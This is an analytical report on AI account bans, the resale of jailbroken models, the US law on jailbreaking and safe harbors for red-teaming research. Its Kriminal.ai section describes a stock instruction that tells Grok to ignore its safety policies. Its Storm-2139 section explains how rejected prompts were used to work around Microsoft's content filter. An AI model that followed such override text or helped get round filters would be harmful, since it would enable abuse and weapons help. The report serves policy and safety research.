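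The best-documented case involves a security researcher known as log4j. On October 23, two days after publishing an analysis of a Samsung TV, log4j reported that OpenAI had closed their account for "cyber abuse". The ban cost log4j about $500 in credit. Log4j said the work was done only on their own equipment and never involved finding or exploiting security flaws.

Three days later, the OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni wrote on X that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and came from "difficult decision boundaries". Gogineni added that OpenAI does not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was fixing the problem. On November 3, log4j posted an email in which OpenAI apologized for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account and restored it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) that the email doesn't mention reverse engineering. The email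 therefore leaves open what exactly triggered the ban.

Nobody has shown that log4j or the other users jailbroke anything. OpenAI's terms forbid reverse-engineering OpenAI's services, but not televisions. The case is therefore evidence about mistakes in enforcement, not about how OpenAI treats jailbreaks.

Other complaints are harder to assess because they come only from the users, and someone banned for a real attack might tell a similar story. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) mentions a user who reported losing a four-year-old account on October 12, and a developer who received a "Cyber Abuse" warning in early November after checking the security of their own code. The problem may be older than the reverse-engineering trend. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes losing an account on June 21 while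 testing their own app, and then losing the appeal. Another user writes in the forum thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives* that a bot rejected their appeal within 10 minutes.

Koebler sees the restrictions as big AI companies protecting big hardware companies from their customers. Matt Brown, a security researcher who uses AI to analyze devices, thinks AI companies set their filters too strictly because they are under pressure not to help criminal hackers. Every block Brown has seen was in the "cyber" category. The evidence fits Brown's account better, since neither company officially bans reverse engineering and OpenAI reversed the best-known ban. Koebler also mentions the closure of Decomp.wtf, a site that helped people reverse-engineer games, but the site's author attributes this to objections from other hobbyists.

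The same kind of false alarm led some Codex users to lose their accounts, while Claude Code users reported refusals but no bans. Anthropic's documented response to a flag is to send the request to an older model. A classifier that can't reliably distinguish hobbyists from hackers does much less damage if it can only block requests.

Brown is now buying hardware to run open-weight models, because the large companies' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model". Brown has already used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor. But a powerful computer is expensive, and running a model on it takes some skill, so most device owners can't easily do the same.

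### Customers without accounts

A ban works best when the account belongs to the person misusing the model, which isn't the case when someone resells access. For example, Kriminal.ai is a subscription chatbot marketed to criminals as having no restrictions. Its operators describe it as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API", but the security company ThreatDown found that it mainly runs on xAI's Grok, as Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (August 2026).

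ThreatDown found that the site's code names Grok as the main model for all chats. The chatbot also identified itself as Grok 4 when the researchers asked it to drop its persona, and it recited an instruction, which Kriminal attaches to every request, telling the model to disregard its safety policies. The code is the stronger evidence, because chatbots can be wrong about which model they are and can invent instructions. The code also names Anthropic's Claude as the model for long texts, but the chatbot did not confirm this, and the code doesn't show how Kriminal got access.

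Subscriptions cost up to $99 a month for about 1,800 messages, or less than 6 cents a message. By its own unverified count, the service had over 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. That would be about eight messages per user, so the service may be much smaller than its advertising suggests.

The provider of the underlying model can't ban Kriminal's customers, because they have no accounts with it. It can ban only the reseller, and only if it can identify the reseller's accounts. A ban would interrupt the service for every customer, but the operators could open new accounts or move to another supplier. Their code already lists two more models, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large, which they reach through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. Llama is an open-weight model, so the operators could also run it themselves, and then no provider could ban them.

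Fixing the jailbreak may therefore be more effective than closing accounts. If Kriminal uses the same instruction for every request, as the chatbot's answer suggests, a model update or classifier that blocks that instruction would affect all customers at once and stop the operators from reusing it with a new account. The operators would then need to find another jailbreak, which may be cheap. Grok 4.5, a later model than the one Kriminal seems to use, was the cheapest to break in FAR.AI's tests.

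Providers also try to stop resale through their contracts. Anthropic forbids users to resell access through unauthorized means, coordinate malicious activity across several accounts, or return under another account after a ban. Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI has required intermediaries to get its approval before they let other people use its models directly, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). An app that only uses a model for its own features doesn't need this approval. Criminals are unlikely to apply, but the rule should make enforcement easier, because OpenAI can now close an unapproved intermediary's account without first proving what its customers did.

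### Suspected work on biological weapons

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had cut off a group of researchers because it suspected from their behavior that they were working on biological weapons, according to the Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*.

Providers have good reason to act on weaker evidence here than in the case of the television, because a researcher banned by mistake can lose money and weeks of work, but help with a biological weapon could contribute to many deaths. However, legitimate research can look like weapons work. The weapons section of Anthropic's policy forbids using Claude to adjust how virulent or transmissible a biological agent is, but weakening a virus to make a vaccine also changes its virulence. Researchers can apply for less restrictive safeguards through Anthropic's Life Sciences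 Verification Program, so scientists in such fields may have to show who they are before they can use the model for their work.

A ban also has limited effect on a determined group. Its members keep their expertise and any answers they have saved, and they can try another company's model or an open-weight one. Sharing information between companies helps address the switch to another company's model, but not the switch to an open-weight one.

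### What a ban costs and what users can do

A banned user can lose money, work and data. OpenAI's terms make payments non-refundable except where the law requires a refund. The company promises to refund unused credit if it discontinues a service, but not if it closes an account for a violation. After a wave of closures in November, some users said they could no longer reach their saved chats, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026). Nobody has verified these reports, some of which involved subscriptions costing $200 a month.

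Anthropic lets people with banned individual accounts log in to export their conversations or delete the account, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. In Europe, OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to warn users before it closes an account so that they can export their data, unless a warning would be inappropriate, harmful or illegal. Elsewhere, it promises advance notice only when it closes an account for inactivity.

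A ban can affect more people than the one who broke a rule. A whole company can lose access to Claude at once, according to the developer's post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*. If Anthropic puts an organization on hold, members whose own accounts are in good standing can ask for a review.

A ban can also end a researcher's series of tests. Anthropic doesn't allow a banned person to continue with a new account or a colleague's, and a colleague who lends an account would also break the rules. Even if another team member has permission to finish the work, that person's account has a different history and may be subject to different safeguards. Testers who keep copies of their transcripts outside the provider's service won't lose their existing results.

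If an appeal fails, the user's options depend on where they live. Outside Europe, OpenAI's terms require both sides to try to settle the dispute informally for up to 60 days. After that, either can start arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating their account, but few are likely to think about a ban at that point. Users can also take an individual claim to a small claims court. The terms rule out class actions, so users who were wrongly banned at the same time can't sue together.

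A user who wins a claim against OpenAI might not get much money, because the terms limit OpenAI's liability to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is higher. For someone who paid $200 a month for a year, the limit is $2,400. The terms also exclude compensation for lost profits and data, which could be the largest losses for someone who depends on the service for work. Local law can override some of these limits.

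Consumers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have stronger rights. They can sue in their local courts under their own country's law, and OpenAI accepts responsibility for losses it causes by breaking the terms. But the same $100 or 12-month limit applies to anyone who uses the service for business, and they must bring their claims in San Francisco courts. A freelance security tester in Berlin may therefore have weaker rights than a hobbyist there who lost an account in the same way.

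## Court cases and copyright law

Providers can also sue people who misuse their models. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that it accused of breaking into its AI service with stolen customer keys and making sexual images of celebrities. Most of its claims depend on the stolen keys, not on how the group got around the safeguards. A paying user who jailbreaks a model through the ordinary chat window breaks the provider's terms, but probably not the main US statute against hacking. Copyright law is less clear, and the US Copyright Office has refused to exempt AI research from the ban on circumventing access controls.

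### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service lets businesses use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. A customer's program can identify itself with an API key, a secret string of letters and numbers. In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' keys to make forbidden images with DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator.

According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the group had stolen the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft did not know exactly how the group had obtained all of them. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), a post published the same day, more definitely describes the keys as credentials exposed in public sources.

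Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and divides its members into creators, providers and users. The creators wrote the software. The providers adapted it and supplied it to others, often at several price levels, and the users made the images. One program let people request images through a simple form, and a relay server sent each request to Microsoft with a stolen key.

The software also tried to stop the service from rewriting users' prompts, which Microsoft does by default for safety. It reported which prompts the content filter had rejected, and Microsoft alleges that this helped the group work out how to get past the company's safeguards. Users made thousands of harmful images.

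Microsoft's usual enforcement doesn't fit misuse through stolen keys. When the company confirms that an account has broken its rules, it normally emails the customer and offers a chance to explain or fix the problem. Suspending these customers would have punished the victims of the theft, so Microsoft canceled and replaced the stolen keys instead.

Microsoft filed the suit on December 19, 2024, in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia, against ten people it could not yet name. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025) notes that the complaint was at first under seal. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. After the filings became public in January, suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other, and some members posted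 the lawyers' personal details online.

On February 27, 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, and said it was preparing to refer members of the group to law enforcement in the US and abroad.

The suit does not seem to have led to a judgment. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a timeline with entries up to June 2026, mentions the court-ordered seizure but no judgment or arrest. It reports arrests and prison sentences in other cases, so Microsoft would probably have mentioned any in this one. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists no news coverage of the case after January 2025.

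The injunction is weak evidence of how the law treats jailbreaking. To get an injunction, a plaintiff has to show that it will probably win, but one strong claim can be enough, and Microsoft had strong claims based on the stolen keys.

### What depends on the stolen keys

The amended complaint contains seven claims. Only one explicitly treats bypassing the content filter as a legal wrong in itself, and even that claim relies mainly on the keys.

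| Claim | What Microsoft alleges | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computer fraud | The defendants entered its computers without authorization | Stolen keys |
| Copyright statute, circumvention | They got past the key system and the content filter | Stolen keys, with the filter as an addition |
| Copyright statute, tools | They supplied tools for getting past access controls | Access controls in general |
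| Trademark | They made or spread harmful images with Microsoft's name in the metadata | The images |
| Racketeering | They ran a joint scheme of wire fraud and fraud with access credentials | Stolen keys |
| Trespass | They used its computers without permission | Stolen keys |
| Interference with contracts | They used up money in its customers' accounts | Stolen keys |

Microsoft also sued three users, apparently living in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, who did not seem to have made any forbidden images. They face the computer-fraud claim because they allegedly used the service without permission, regardless of what they asked it to do. The same reasoning could apply to someone who asked only harmless questions with a stolen key, but not to a customer who jailbreaks the service with their own key.

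The complaint doesn't include a claim for breach of contract. Microsoft's customer agreement forbids customers to "work around any technical limitations" in its products, but people who used someone else's key may never have accepted the agreement. Microsoft did claim breach of contract in a 2026 suit over a service that made malware look like trustworthy software. internetcases' *Computer Crime* (2026) reports that two of those defendants had allegedly opened more than 580 fraudulent accounts with Microsoft. They had presumably accepted its terms each time.

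### Breaking a contract and breaking into a computer

A provider can seek compensation from a user who breaks its terms, but a breach of contract alone is not a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking, carries criminal penalties and lets victims sue. It applies to people who access a computer "without authorization" and, in some provisions, to people who exceed their authorized access.

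Two court decisions rejected or narrowed the idea that breaking a website's terms makes access unauthorized. That idea would let companies turn their own rules into criminal law.

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers planned to test whether hiring websites discriminated against some groups by creating fake profiles of employers and job seekers. The sites' terms prohibited fake profiles, and the researchers feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A federal district court in Washington, D.C., concluded that the plan would not violate the Act. In the court's view, access is unauthorized only if someone gets past a barrier, such as a password check, that tests whether they are entitled to the information. The court therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether prosecuting the researchers would violate their right to free speech. Its decision does not bind other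 courts.

The Supreme Court took up a similar question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had used his valid password to look up a license plate in a police database in return for money. This broke department policy, but the Court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorized access. The statute covers people who obtain information from files, folders or databases that are closed to them, but not people who misuse information they are allowed to access.

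In *Van Buren*, the Court described authorization as a gate that is either up or down. A footnote left open whether only technical barriers can close the gate or whether a contract or policy can too. The decision therefore makes it harder to treat a breach of terms as a computer crime, but does not rule it out entirely.

### A paying user in the chat window

The provision that Microsoft used against Storm-2139 covers only access without authorization, and requires both damage and loss. A paying user who logs in with their own password has authorization. A provider suing such a user would more likely have to argue that the user exceeded their access and obtained information they were not entitled to.

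The provider's best argument is that a safety classifier is a technical barrier and not just a clause in a contract. Microsoft, for example, lets only approved customers fully control the content filters for OpenAI's models. The company could argue that the filters block everyone else from certain answers, and that a jailbreak gets around this block much as a stolen password gets around a login.

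But unlike a password, a classifier checks the request rather than the user's identity, so it would not make access unauthorized under the test in *Sandvig*. The user is already allowed to send text to the model, and the model writes the forbidden answer in response to the prompt rather than retrieving it from a closed folder. Refusal training also has no exact boundary, so a user could not know in advance which sentence would turn permitted access into a crime. These arguments seem stronger, but *Van Buren* doesn't settle the matter.

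The risk is higher if a jailbreak exposes stored information. If a prompt makes an assistant reveal another customer's files, the user has obtained data from a place closed to them, which is close to what the Supreme Court described. A secret system prompt is a harder case because it is stored information the provider meant to hide, but the model receives it as part of the user's own conversation.

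The statute separately forbids sending a command to intentionally damage a computer without authorization, even if the sender was allowed to use the computer. Damage means harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems. A prompt that makes an agent delete a company's records could cause such damage, whereas a harmful answer in one conversation leaves the model unchanged.

A ban can also change a user's legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that breaking a website's terms is not enough for liability under the statute. But the court found that the company had violated the statute by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook expressly withdrew permission and tried to block it. Someone who opens a new account after a ban to continue jailbreaking may therefore take a greater risk than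 someone who jailbreaks from an account in good standing. The decision came before *Van Buren*, so courts may not apply it the same way to a service that anyone can join.

No company in these cases sued a user only for jailbreaking a model. The Storm-2139 suit comes closest, but it also involves stolen keys and resale. A dispute about jailbreaking alone might stay out of public view if it goes to private arbitration, which OpenAI's terms allow outside Europe.

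### Copyright law and access controls

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress passed it in 1998, mainly to protect films, music and software from digital copying. It covers measures that, in normal operation, require information or a process approved by the copyright owner to access the work. A separate rule forbids supplying tools made mainly for circumvention.

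An API key fits this definition well, since Microsoft's software doesn't respond without one. A content filter fits less well because it reads prompts and results and blocks some of them, without requiring the user to supply anything.

Microsoft nevertheless argues that the filter controls access. The company describes its filtering software as a creative work, shaped by "nuanced artistic and safety considerations", and claims that the defendants got past the filter to reach parts of its software otherwise closed to them. If a court accepted this argument without relying on the stolen keys, a paying user who jailbreaks a model could also violate section 1201.

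A plaintiff can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving its actual losses. Microsoft counts at least 2,500 acts, so it could claim between $500,000 and $6.25 million. At the same rates, a researcher who recorded 900 successful jailbreaks in an automated test could owe between $180,000 and $2.25 million if each success counted as a separate act.

*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) shows how a court might approach the question. A company sold a program that played World of Warcraft automatically. Blizzard's terms prohibited such programs, and it used detection software to keep them off its servers. The same appeals court that later decided *Power Ventures* held that players who broke this rule were not infringing copyright, but that the seller had violated section 1201. Its program got past the detection software and gave players access to the live game world, which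 copyright protected.

A provider could compare a jailbroken model to Blizzard's game world. But the player reached a protected work that Blizzard had created, while the jailbreaker receives new text. The Copyright Office says copyright does not protect text written entirely by a machine. The model's parameters may be protected, but they stay on the provider's servers whether or not the jailbreak works.

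Courts also disagree about whether circumvention must be connected to copyright infringement. The Federal Circuit, another appeals court, required such a connection in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a dispute over garage door remotes, but the court in the Blizzard case did not. A user who gets forbidden instructions from a chatbot usually copies nothing that belongs to the provider, so the outcome could depend on which court hears the case.

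### The refused exemption for AI research

Every three years, the Copyright Office reviews requests for temporary exemptions from the ban on circumvention. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, recommends which to grant, and the Librarian of Congress makes the final decision. Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban is likely to hinder lawful uses of copyrighted works over the next three years.

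The existing exemption for good-faith security research covers only programs on lawfully acquired devices or on computers whose owner or operator has agreed to the test. A researcher can meet this condition by running an open-weight model on their own computer. ChatGPT and Claude run on computers that others control, so testers of those products need permission.

In the review that ended in October 2024, a petitioner asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. Supporters such as the Hacking Policy Council, a group of technology and security companies, wanted it to also cover research on other harmful or untrustworthy behavior. They argued that the existing exemption protects people who look for security flaws but may not protect those who test whether a model discriminates or gives dangerous answers. Fear of a lawsuit could discourage such research even if the researchers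 would win.

The Register acknowledged that the research was important but recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian agreed. The main reason was that the problems supporters described came from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from section 1201. A company that dislikes a test can close the tester's account, and a copyright exemption would not prevent that. The Register added that Congress and other agencies might be better placed to address the issue.

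This reasoning is convincing about account bans. It is less helpful to a researcher who fears a claim like Microsoft's, because refusing the exemption did not establish that jailbreaking is lawful under section 1201. An exemption would have removed the risk of a section 1201 claim for the tests it covered, but researchers could still have faced claims under the computer-fraud statute or for breach of contract. It also would not have protected people who supply jailbreaking tools, since these exemptions apply only to the act of circumvention.

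The current exemptions last until October 2027. The Copyright Office invited petitions for the previous review in June 2023, about 16 months before the decision, so a similar schedule would start the next review in mid-2026. A refused request does not carry over, so supporters have to petition again and would need better evidence that section 1201, and not just the threat of a ban, prevents research.

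### The Justice Department's policy

In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. Researchers must also use what they learn mainly to make that type of product or service, or its users, safer or more secure. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet about it is not acting in good faith.

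Whether this covers tests for harmful output depends on what counts as a security flaw. A jailbreak that gets past a classifier and obtains help with a cyberattack probably qualifies, because the classifier is meant to prevent misuse. A test of whether a model gives worse career advice to women is harder to describe as a search for security flaws, although its results could make the service safer.

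The Justice Department's computer crime section supported an AI exemption during the Copyright Office's review and argued that good-faith research on harmful outputs deserved the same treatment as security research. This suggests that prosecutors have little interest in charging such researchers. But the support for a new exemption also suggests that existing protections don't clearly cover the research.

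The policy also directs prosecutors not to charge someone with exceeding authorized access merely for breaking a website's terms, which may matter more to ordinary users. One of the department's examples is creating fictional accounts on hiring sites, much as the researchers in *Sandvig* had planned. For such a charge, code or configuration, rather than a contract, must close off part of the computer. The policy leaves open whether a classifier, which is made of code, does this or only limits what the model will write.

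The policy is a set of instructions to federal prosecutors, not a law, and the department can change it. It does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a provider from suing.

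## Protection for researchers who test restricted models

The Justice Department's policy leaves a provider free to sue a researcher who jailbreaks its model or close their account. But the provider can promise not to take either step against people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. This promise is called a safe harbor. Many software companies offer one to people who look for security flaws, but it usually doesn't cover jailbreaks. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI developers to protect tests of model behavior too. Since then, a few developers have set up ways to report jailbreaks, and some give vetted users models with fewer restrictions.

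### A promise not to sue and a promise not to ban

The proposal has two parts because a company can end a research project by closing an account, even if it never sues anyone. Under the legal safe harbor, the company promises not to take or threaten legal action over good-faith research. It declares the research authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, gives up claims under section 1201 of the copyright statute, and waives the parts of its terms that would forbid the tests. If someone else sues the researcher, the company makes it known that the research was done in good faith.

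These declarations would settle much of what the courts have left open for one company's systems. A jailbreak can hardly be unauthorized access if the company that runs the computer has authorized it. But a company can give up only its own claims. Longpre and colleagues point out that researchers could still face criminal charges, for example because some images are illegal to generate in certain countries even as a test. They want governments to issue guidance for such cases.

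The technical safe harbor protects accounts. The company promises to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, to offer a transparent appeal, and to restore accounts that it penalized by mistake. It also promises not to limit research because the results might hurt its interests.

In return, researchers have to:

- test only the systems that the rules include
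- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days
- avoid disrupting the service or harming its users
- stop if a flaw exposes other people's data, report it immediately and delete any copies

Both promises would cover tests for any behavior that the usage policy forbids, not just security flaws. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of the legal safe harbor is that the company must not be the only judge of a researcher's good faith. In 2024, Anthropic and Meta reserved that decision for themselves, so a researcher could follow every rule and still not know whether the promise applied.

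### Seven developers in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of seven developers. None of them clearly protected all good-faith research on model behavior.

| Developer | Legal protection for researchers | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives users some reason for a block | Accepts appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and some model safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
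| Google | None | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | None, but its usage policy allowed adversarial tests | No | No | No |

In response to an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor in January 2024 to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though it remained unclear exactly which tests these terms covered. Cohere required testers to report any forbidden output immediately and made no promise about lawsuits.

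The comparison covers what companies wrote, which can differ from what they did. The team found that OpenAI often enforced its usage policy loosely, so researchers could run many tests that its terms forbade. Loose enforcement gives researchers little security, because a company can start enforcing its rules at any time.

### How bans affect research

The team knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. It withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check whether those suspensions were justified. The one case it describes concerns copyright rather than jailbreaking. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the proposal, had helped show that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account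 without warning or explanation. Suspensions can quickly cost hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and opening a new account is difficult because companies also block the user's credit card and email address.

Fear of a ban also affects researchers who never lose an account. Many use the same account for several projects, so a ban over one risky test could stop all of them. In informal conversations, researchers told the team they waited to see what happened to the first people who tried a new kind of test. Some tested milder attacks than the ones they thought were important, or shared sensitive findings only with friends. Many preferred to study Meta's Llama 2, which they could run on their own computers without an account.

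If researchers often change their plans in this way, published research overrepresents open-weight models and mild requests, and gives less information about the products most people use. But the team doesn't say how many researchers did so, and it spoke only to people who had gone ahead with safety research, so it would have missed anyone who gave up entirely.

### What has changed since the proposal

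A year later, some of the same researchers found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*). Developers have changed some of their rules and programs, but not all in the same direction.

Anthropic had no appeals process in the 2024 comparison but now has one. Its usage policy lets researchers bypass safeguards with prior authorization, and the company runs two programs for jailbreak reports. OpenAI has also opened new programs, but its terms of use still make no exception for research. Researchers would have to rely on the separate safe harbor, whose scope was unclear from the start. Google and Meta still excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programs in August 2026, according to Gleave.

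HackerOne, which runs reporting programs for other companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* explicitly covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures. It meets the main condition that Longpre and colleagues set, because a company that adopts it can't decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. If they disagree, they should look to common practice in security research. The company also can't withdraw the protection retroactively.

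Companies have to opt in, however, and adopting the safe harbor doesn't change which systems a program covers, so a company could display HackerOne's badge and still leave its chatbot out. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, companies that adopt the safe harbor promise, among other things, not to take legal action against researchers and to support those sued by others. These promises correspond to the legal safe harbor, and a researcher would still need to know whether the company might close their account.

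CyberScoop also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have kept tighter control over outside testing. OpenAI, for example, selects the members of its tester network, commissions their work and decides who gets each job. Some work only five to ten hours a year.

New US state laws may not help researchers much. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills on advanced AI and found that they regulate developers, not researchers. None contains a safe harbor for security research done with the help of AI.

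### Impostors, monitoring and leaks

A promise not to ban researchers is riskier than a promise not to sue them, because a company that hesitates to ban an account may leave a dangerous user online for longer. If the company only gives up lawsuits over good-faith research, it can still use its classifiers, close accounts, and sue people who break the rules.

Someone who wants help with a weapon could pose as a researcher. Longpre and colleagues propose that universities, nonprofits or public bodies vet researchers on the companies' behalf. Each institution would receive its own API keys, decide which researchers may use them, and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan played a similar role when outside researchers studied data from Meta's social networks.

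The team also outlines a system that combines registration with later review:

1. Researchers register before they start, giving their institution, their API key, a timeline and the forbidden topics they want to test.
2. If the company's systems flag an account, staff check whether it is registered. They can suspend an unregistered account as usual.
3. For a registered account, they check whether the institution is recognized, the activity matches the plan, and the researcher has followed the disclosure rules.
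4. If they still have concerns, they can suspend the account and contact the institution. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in about 30 days.

Requiring researchers to belong to a recognized institution would probably stop most impostors, because few could get a university to vouch for them, but it would also exclude capable people who work alone. A later review can restore or close an account, but it can't take back an answer that has already helped someone build a weapon. Vetting in advance therefore makes more sense for research on weapons, while later review may be enough for tests of bias or offensive language. Thieves such as the Storm-2139 group would also want registered keys, because the company would be slower to ban those keys.

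Exemptions could also weaken monitoring, because a researcher's automated attacks look much like a criminal's. Registration partly solves this, since the company still monitors the account and changes only how it responds to what it finds. The proposal is less clear about classifiers. It would protect researchers from "moderation" as well as suspension, but a test with the classifiers switched off wouldn't show what an ordinary user can get from the product. For most jailbreak tests, a company should leave the classifiers on and exempt researchers only from bans.

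Finally, researchers may publish methods that criminals can use. The proposal relies on the usual 90 days of confidentiality, which can be enough time to train and release a new classifier, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5 in less than three weeks. The delay doesn't help with open-weight models, because developers can't repair them after release. Longpre and colleagues believe that the benefits of wider testing outweigh the risk of misuse, but acknowledge that the trade-off needs more empirical study.

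### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

A researcher who finds a jailbreak needs a way to tell the developer. Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, and Rich Barton-Cooper of the research program MATS argue that often no good way exists. In August 2026, they found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with specific routes for reporting jailbreaks. The table compares three of these routes.

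| Program | What it accepts | Reward | Who can take part | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | Up to $35,000 | Accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | None | Anyone | Publication once the timing is coordinated |
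| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 in one programming app | $25,000 | Accepted applicants, for about three months | Non-disclosure agreement |

Companies also pay for other kinds of flaws. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public safety program for problems such as prompt injection that hijacks an AI agent. The program excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI invites researchers to apply for occasional private campaigns instead (OpenAI, 2026). For ordinary security flaws, OpenAI pays up to $172,000 including bonuses, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). The difference exists partly because a single security flaw may expose many customers' data at once.

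These programs have different standards for reliability. OpenAI's public program accepts a hijacking attack only if it works at least 50% of the time. In a test of ten attempts, an attack that works exactly half the time has a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. The company could therefore reject a valid report by chance if it makes only a few attempts.

The biology bounty for GPT-5.5 was stricter. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that a jailbreak had to get through all five of OpenAI's questions. A jailbreak that works 90% of the time on each question, independently, would get through all five in a single pass only 59% of the time. An attack could therefore meet FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak without earning a reward.

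Anthropic pays on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are. It uses its own unpublished rubric and decides at its "sole criteria and discretion", according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Gleave and Barton-Cooper object that companies have a reason to underrate jailbreaks, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside tests. They welcome Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity, but want similar public criteria for other fields.

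### Reports that get no answer

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI don't accept jailbreaks in their vulnerability disclosure programs. Google argues that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and refers users to the feedback buttons in its products. Gleave and Barton-Cooper tried the buttons and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal, but can't explain the method that produced it. Google also doesn't promise to act on these reports. Gleave and Barton-Cooper dispute Google's reasoning because some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. The quick fix for Fable 5 partly supports them, though it covered only one technique.

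SpaceXAI refers people to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. SpaceXAI may have fixed the jailbreak without telling Barton-Cooper, but a researcher who isn't told has no way of knowing whether it is safe to publish.

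Gleave and Barton-Cooper suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could later help someone sue them for negligence. As evidence that companies worry about liability, they point to OpenAI's support in April 2026 for a bill that would have limited it, though OpenAI later withdrew that support. This doesn't show that any company has ignored a jailbreak report to avoid being sued.

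They also write that a researcher who isn't accepted into a bounty program, or won't sign its agreement, has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak related to weapons of mass destruction. This seems too strong for biology, because Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has offered a public form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. However, the usage policy still requires authorization to look for such jailbreaks, so anyone who submits the form without authorization may be admitting to a breach of contract.

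### What researchers may say afterwards

Members of Anthropic's biology program may say that the program exists and that they take part. Without the company's consent, they may not reveal any information about the models they tested or disclose a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Other laboratories therefore can't try to repeat the result, and readers of published research won't learn that the jailbreak existed.

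Secrecy also makes it harder to warn other companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers security flaws, encourages researchers to report a flaw separately to each AI company it affects. The biology program's agreement seems to forbid researchers from reporting jailbreaks to other companies without Anthropic's consent, even though a jailbreak found on one model may well work on others. Researchers in Anthropic's cybersecurity program are free to tell other companies. Gleave and Barton-Cooper attribute this openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the government's order against Fable 5.

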